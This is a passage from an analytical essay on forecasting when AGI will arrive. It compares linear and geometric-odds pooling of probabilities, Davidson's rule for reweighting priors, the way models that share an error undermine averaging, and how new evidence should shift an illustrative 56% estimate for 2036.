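The whole analysis might be misconceived, perhaps because time horizons are not evidence about AGI and the transformer is the wrong advance to count from. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance of this can use the base rate alone in that case, which gives $0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.026$, or about 56%. The choice of base rate hardly matters, since replacing 2.6% with the 12% from Laplace's rule raises the total by only two points. The chance that the analysis is misconceived matters much more, because raising it from 20% to 50% lowers the total to 36%. The 2.6% is also rather low as a fallback, since recent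 progress would still be some evidence even if this analysis of it were wrong.

The next table varies the inputs but leaves out the fallback. The middle column covers the case where AGI needs two advances that arrive independently.

| Chance that current methods suffice | Total if the other case gives 47% | Total if it gives 22% (two advances needed) | Total if it gives 2.6% (bare base rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
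| 30% | 58% | 41% | 27% |
| 60% | 70% | 60% | 52% |
| 90% | 81% | 79% | 77% |

In the 47% column, tripling the chance that current methods suffice moves the total by only 23 points. Someone who thinks a replacement would come fairly soon can therefore mostly ignore the argument about language models. In the 2.6% column, the same change moves the total by 50 points, so the total depends almost entirely on that argument. Two people who argue about whether language models can reason may really disagree about how long a replacement would take.

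The forecast in the example is for AGI, and transformative AI would come somewhat later. With a two-year lag, transformative AI by 2036 would require AGI by 2034. That would leave only six years to find a new method, so the 47% would fall to 40%. If the 85% also fell to 75%, the total would be 61% instead of 70%.

### Linear and geometric averages

The ordinary average of probabilities, used so far, is called a linear average. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the odds together, each raised to the power of its weight:

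$$\text{pooled odds} = o_1^{\,w_1} \times o_2^{\,w_2}$$

With equal weights on 70% and 2.6%, the linear average is 36%. The geometric mean of the odds, 2.33 and 0.027, is 0.25, which corresponds to a probability of 20%. With 80% of the weight on the 70% figure, the linear average is 57% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 49%.

The geometric mean responds much more to extreme probabilities than the linear average does. If the 2.6% were 0.026%, the linear average would barely change, from 36% to 35%, while the geometric result would drop from 20% to about 2%. Its defenders see this as a strength, because someone who gives a very low probability may have a very good reason. The geometric mean also fits well with Bayes' rule. If several forecasters see the same evidence and agree on how strong it is, they get the same geometric result whether they pool their forecasts before or after updating,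 while the order does affect a linear average.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for the linear average. One argument is that probabilities obtained from the geometric mean of the odds may not sum to 100%. Suppose that exactly one of three things will happen, and each of three experts gives a different one of them 50% and the other two 25% each. By symmetry each should get a third, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 32.5% to each, for a total of 97.5%. A forecast of AGI has the same problem if the three possibilities are arrival before 2035, arrival later and no arrival at all. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability for one period depends on how the forecaster divided up the other possibilities.

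The post's other main argument is that a linear average is exactly right when one source is correct and nobody knows which. It is also safer with unreliable sources, because a single absurdly low number can't pull the result down to nearly zero. This matters here because some forecasters think AGI may be impossible. Davidson gives that possibility 10% of the initial weight, which lowers a linear average by about a tenth, whereas any weight on a probability of zero makes a geometric mean zero.

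A commenter gave a counterexample in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The linear average is one in 100, which makes a cheap ticket seem worth buying. Another commenter answered that sometimes the tenth person is the only one who looked up the facts. Others pointed to data from Metaculus, where geometric means and medians have been more accurate than linear averages on questions with known answers.

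A simulation by one of the commenters suggests why. The simulated experts all followed the same stream of news but stopped at different times. The geometric mean did better because it gives more influence to extreme probabilities, which tended to come from the experts who stopped later and so knew more.

When a forecaster combines 70% with 2.6%, however, the extreme figure comes from the method that uses the least information. The forecaster has no reason to give it extra influence for being extreme, so the linear average suits this case better. Epoch AI similarly used linear averages for models and the geometric mean of odds for the overall judgements of forecasters, who had presumably taken most of the available evidence into account.

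When the sources have independent evidence, the estimates should be combined by updating a shared prior rather than by either method. Suppose everyone starts at 10% and two experts, using separate evidence, each move to 25%. Each expert's evidence triples the odds, so together they raise the odds ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. The combined estimate is 50%, whereas any average of the two experts' estimates would be 25%.

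### How to set the weights

#### Reweighting by past success

Davidson's report includes a rule for weighting rival priors. The forecaster gives each prior a starting weight, multiplies it by the probability that the prior assigned to what has happened since, and rescales the weights to add up to 100%. The table applies this rule to three first-trial probabilities with equal starting weights, using the 64 years without AGI up to 2020.

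| First-trial probability | Starting weight | Chance it gave to no AGI by the end of 2020 | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 33% | 12% | 7% |
| 1/100 | 33% | 61% | 36% |
| 1/1000 | 33% | 94% | 56% |

The reweighting lowers the combined probability of AGI by 2036, as estimated at the end of 2020, from 9.5% to 5.4%. The prior that made early success likely loses most of its weight. The two more conservative priors still have fairly similar weights, because 64 years without AGI is too short a period to distinguish between them.

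The starting weights have to be the ones a forecaster would have chosen without knowing about the failure. A forecaster who lowers the weight on the 1/10 prior because AGI didn't arrive in the 1960s, and then applies the rule, has counted the same evidence against it twice.

The probability assigned to AGI being impossible grows in the same way as years pass without AGI, and it grows more if the alternative hypothesis was optimistic. Davidson found that an initial 20% rises to only 23% by 2020 when the alternative is a first-trial probability of 1/300, but to 67% when it is 1/10. He takes this as a reason to avoid such high first-trial probabilities, since 64 years without AGI shouldn't convince anyone that it can't be built.

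#### Track records

The same rule could in principle set the weights on whole kinds of argument. However, the evidence from 2021 to 2026 would move equal weights only to 55% for Davidson's 1/300 and 45% for a much bolder forecast. The AI specialists' lead over the superforecasters on benchmark questions in the 2022 tournament would raise the specialists' weight from 50% to between 67% and 75%, but only for benchmark forecasts.

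These samples are very small, and researchers have wanted better ones for years. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked a panel of experts which questions and methods the field should prioritize. Only 15 of the 32 invited experts took part. The panel favoured a wide variety of methods and ranked checking earlier forecasts among its highest priorities.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe one clear success for extrapolation. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line, correctly predicting a win over Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess had a rating scale that applied to both people and machines, so they knew what level the line had to reach. This is a reason to give trend lines a lot of weight for measured quantities, such as benchmark scores,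 and less for AGI, which has no such scale.

When the estimates come from people, the weights should depend on how those people reason. Snodin gave 10% of his outside view to forecasters who expected AI soon and 10% to one who expected it late. A commenter objected that he seemed to have included whatever forecasts happened to be around, and would have preferred him to give weight to people whose reasoning he had examined and couldn't fault.

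#### Longer horizons

Technology-agnostic estimates deserve more weight for distant dates than for near ones. The error in a trend line grows with every year of extrapolation, and the growth in compute behind current trends can't last far into the 2030s.

A forecaster shouldn't simply average the two estimates with different weights for different dates. Suppose the detailed analysis gives a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 80% by 2050, while the base rate gives 2.6% and 6%. If the base rate gets 20% of the weight for 2036 and 50% for 2050, the combined forecast is 57% by 2036 and 43% by 2050. The probability can't be lower for the later date, because anything that arrives by 2036 has also arrived by 2050.

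Davidson's rule avoids the problem. The probability of no AGI by the end of 2036 is 30% under the detailed analysis and 97% under the base rate. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the weight on the base rate rises from 20% to 45%, and the chance within the detailed analysis that current methods suffice falls from 60% to 30%. The forecaster can use these new weights today to estimate the chance that AGI arrives in 2037 or later, given that it hasn't arrived by the end of 2036. The technology-agnostic estimate then has more influence over the later years, and the cumulative probability never falls.

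### Errors that averaging doesn't remove

#### Counting compute growth twice

Davidson's compute version already includes the growth of training runs, which is why it gives 1.3% for 2027 instead of 0.27%. A forecaster who starts from 1.3% and then raises it because training runs are growing fast counts that growth twice. Averaging the compute version with a scaling extrapolation causes a milder form of this problem, because the two estimates look independent but both rise when compute does.

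The simplest solution is to base the technology-agnostic estimate on calendar years and use compute only in the architecture-specific one. The 2.6% in the worked example is calculated this way.

#### Averaging models that share a mistake

Averaging reduces errors only if they are independent. If each of $n$ models has an error of its own of typical size $e$, and all of them share another of size $c$, the typical error of their average is:

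$$\sqrt{c^2 + \frac{e^2}{n}}$$

If $c$ and $e$ are both ten years, one model is typically off by about 14 years and the average of four by about 11. Averaging more models reduces the typical error further, but never below ten years.

Cotra's model and Davidson's later one shared an error that averaging could not remove. Both used the same low figure for algorithmic progress, which made both forecasts too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives their medians as 2053 and 2043. Someone who averaged them in 2023 would have got 2048 and might have been reassured that two careful models were only ten years apart.

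A forecaster can check whether several models are independent by listing the inputs they share, changing one at a time across all the models, and seeing how far the average date moves. If changing one shared input moves all the dates by a decade, the forecaster should treat the models as roughly one estimate.

#### Averaging estimates that have no basis

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to combining estimates that aren't tied to anything real. He gives the example of a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could work out the date of the disaster without knowing the current minimum. Yudkowsky argues that someone who guesses the missing numbers in several ways, puts wide ranges around them and combines the results still has nonsense, because "doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not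 save you."

Averaging adds no information. In the worked example, the 60% is a judgement, the 47% depends on choosing the transformer as the last comparable advance, and the 2.6% depends on Davidson's choice of 1/300. The combined figure of 56% looks precise but is no better founded than those inputs.

The best reply is that people have to act in the meantime, and their decisions imply a probability even if nobody states it. A government that puts off a five-year safeguard because nobody can date AGI is acting as if early arrival were unlikely. Even Yudkowsky recommends that people who can't find a better model put a probability distribution on their ignorance, as long as they remember that it describes their own state of mind. Scott Alexander similarly treats the successors of Cotra's model as small updates that turn near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty. He adds that a forecast's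 flaws are no reason to assume that everything will stay normal, because the forecast can be wrong in either direction.

Combining the estimates can also show which conclusions depend on the guesses. A forecaster who gave current methods only a 10% chance of succeeding, and used the base rate for the case in which they fail, would still get 11% for AGI by 2036. To get well below 10%, a forecaster would have to be nearly certain that language models are a dead end, expect a long delay even if they aren't, or strongly distrust the whole analysis. The combined estimate may therefore be enough for a decision that depends on whether the chance is above 5%, even though nobody can show that 56% is a better estimate than 40%.

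### What new evidence should change

Splitting the forecast makes it easier to update, because most news affects only one or two of the numbers. The last table starts from the worked example and keeps the base rate's weight at 20%. Its figures are also illustrative, but the direction of each change should be the same for most starting points.

A slowing trend lowers both the chance that current methods suffice for AGI and the chance that they reach it by 2036. The table assumes that a slowdown is twice as likely if they don't suffice, which reduces the chance that they do from 60% to 43%. A shortage of power, chips or money would slow progress whether or not language models can reach AGI, so it delays arrival without changing the 60%. It also somewhat lowers the chance that a replacement reaches AGI by 2036, because the replacement would probably need the same data centres. A shortage of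 training text would have an effect closer to that of a slowing trend if developers couldn't make up for it with other kinds of training.

Which numbers a new method changes depends on how much it differs from current methods. If developers add another successful stage of training to language models, as they did with reasoning models, that counts in favour of current methods. If a different kind of system starts to beat language models at learning long, unfamiliar jobs, the Lindy wait may be over, leaving only the time needed to develop that system. The table uses 75% for this case because the new system might also lack something.

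An uneventful year also changes the numbers. The last row assumes that, if current methods suffice, there was a 10% chance of AGI in 2027. None of these events changes the base rate much. If the detailed analysis's short-term predictions keep turning out wrong, the base rate should get more weight.

| Event | Current methods suffice | AGI by 2036 if they do | AGI by 2036 if they don't | Base rate | Combined forecast |
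|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 85% | 47% | 2.6% | 56% |
| Time horizons grow more slowly than their long-run trend, and the test isn't at fault | 43% | 70% | 47% | 2.6% | 46% |
| Power, chips or money run short | 60% | 65% | 40% | 2.6% | 45% |
| A new stage of training greatly improves language models | 70% | 90% | 47% | 2.6% | 62% |
| A different kind of system overtakes language models where they are weakest | 50% | 85% | 75% | 2.6% | 65% |
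| 2027 passes on trend, with no AGI and no comparable advance | 57% | 83% | 41% | 2.4% | 53% |
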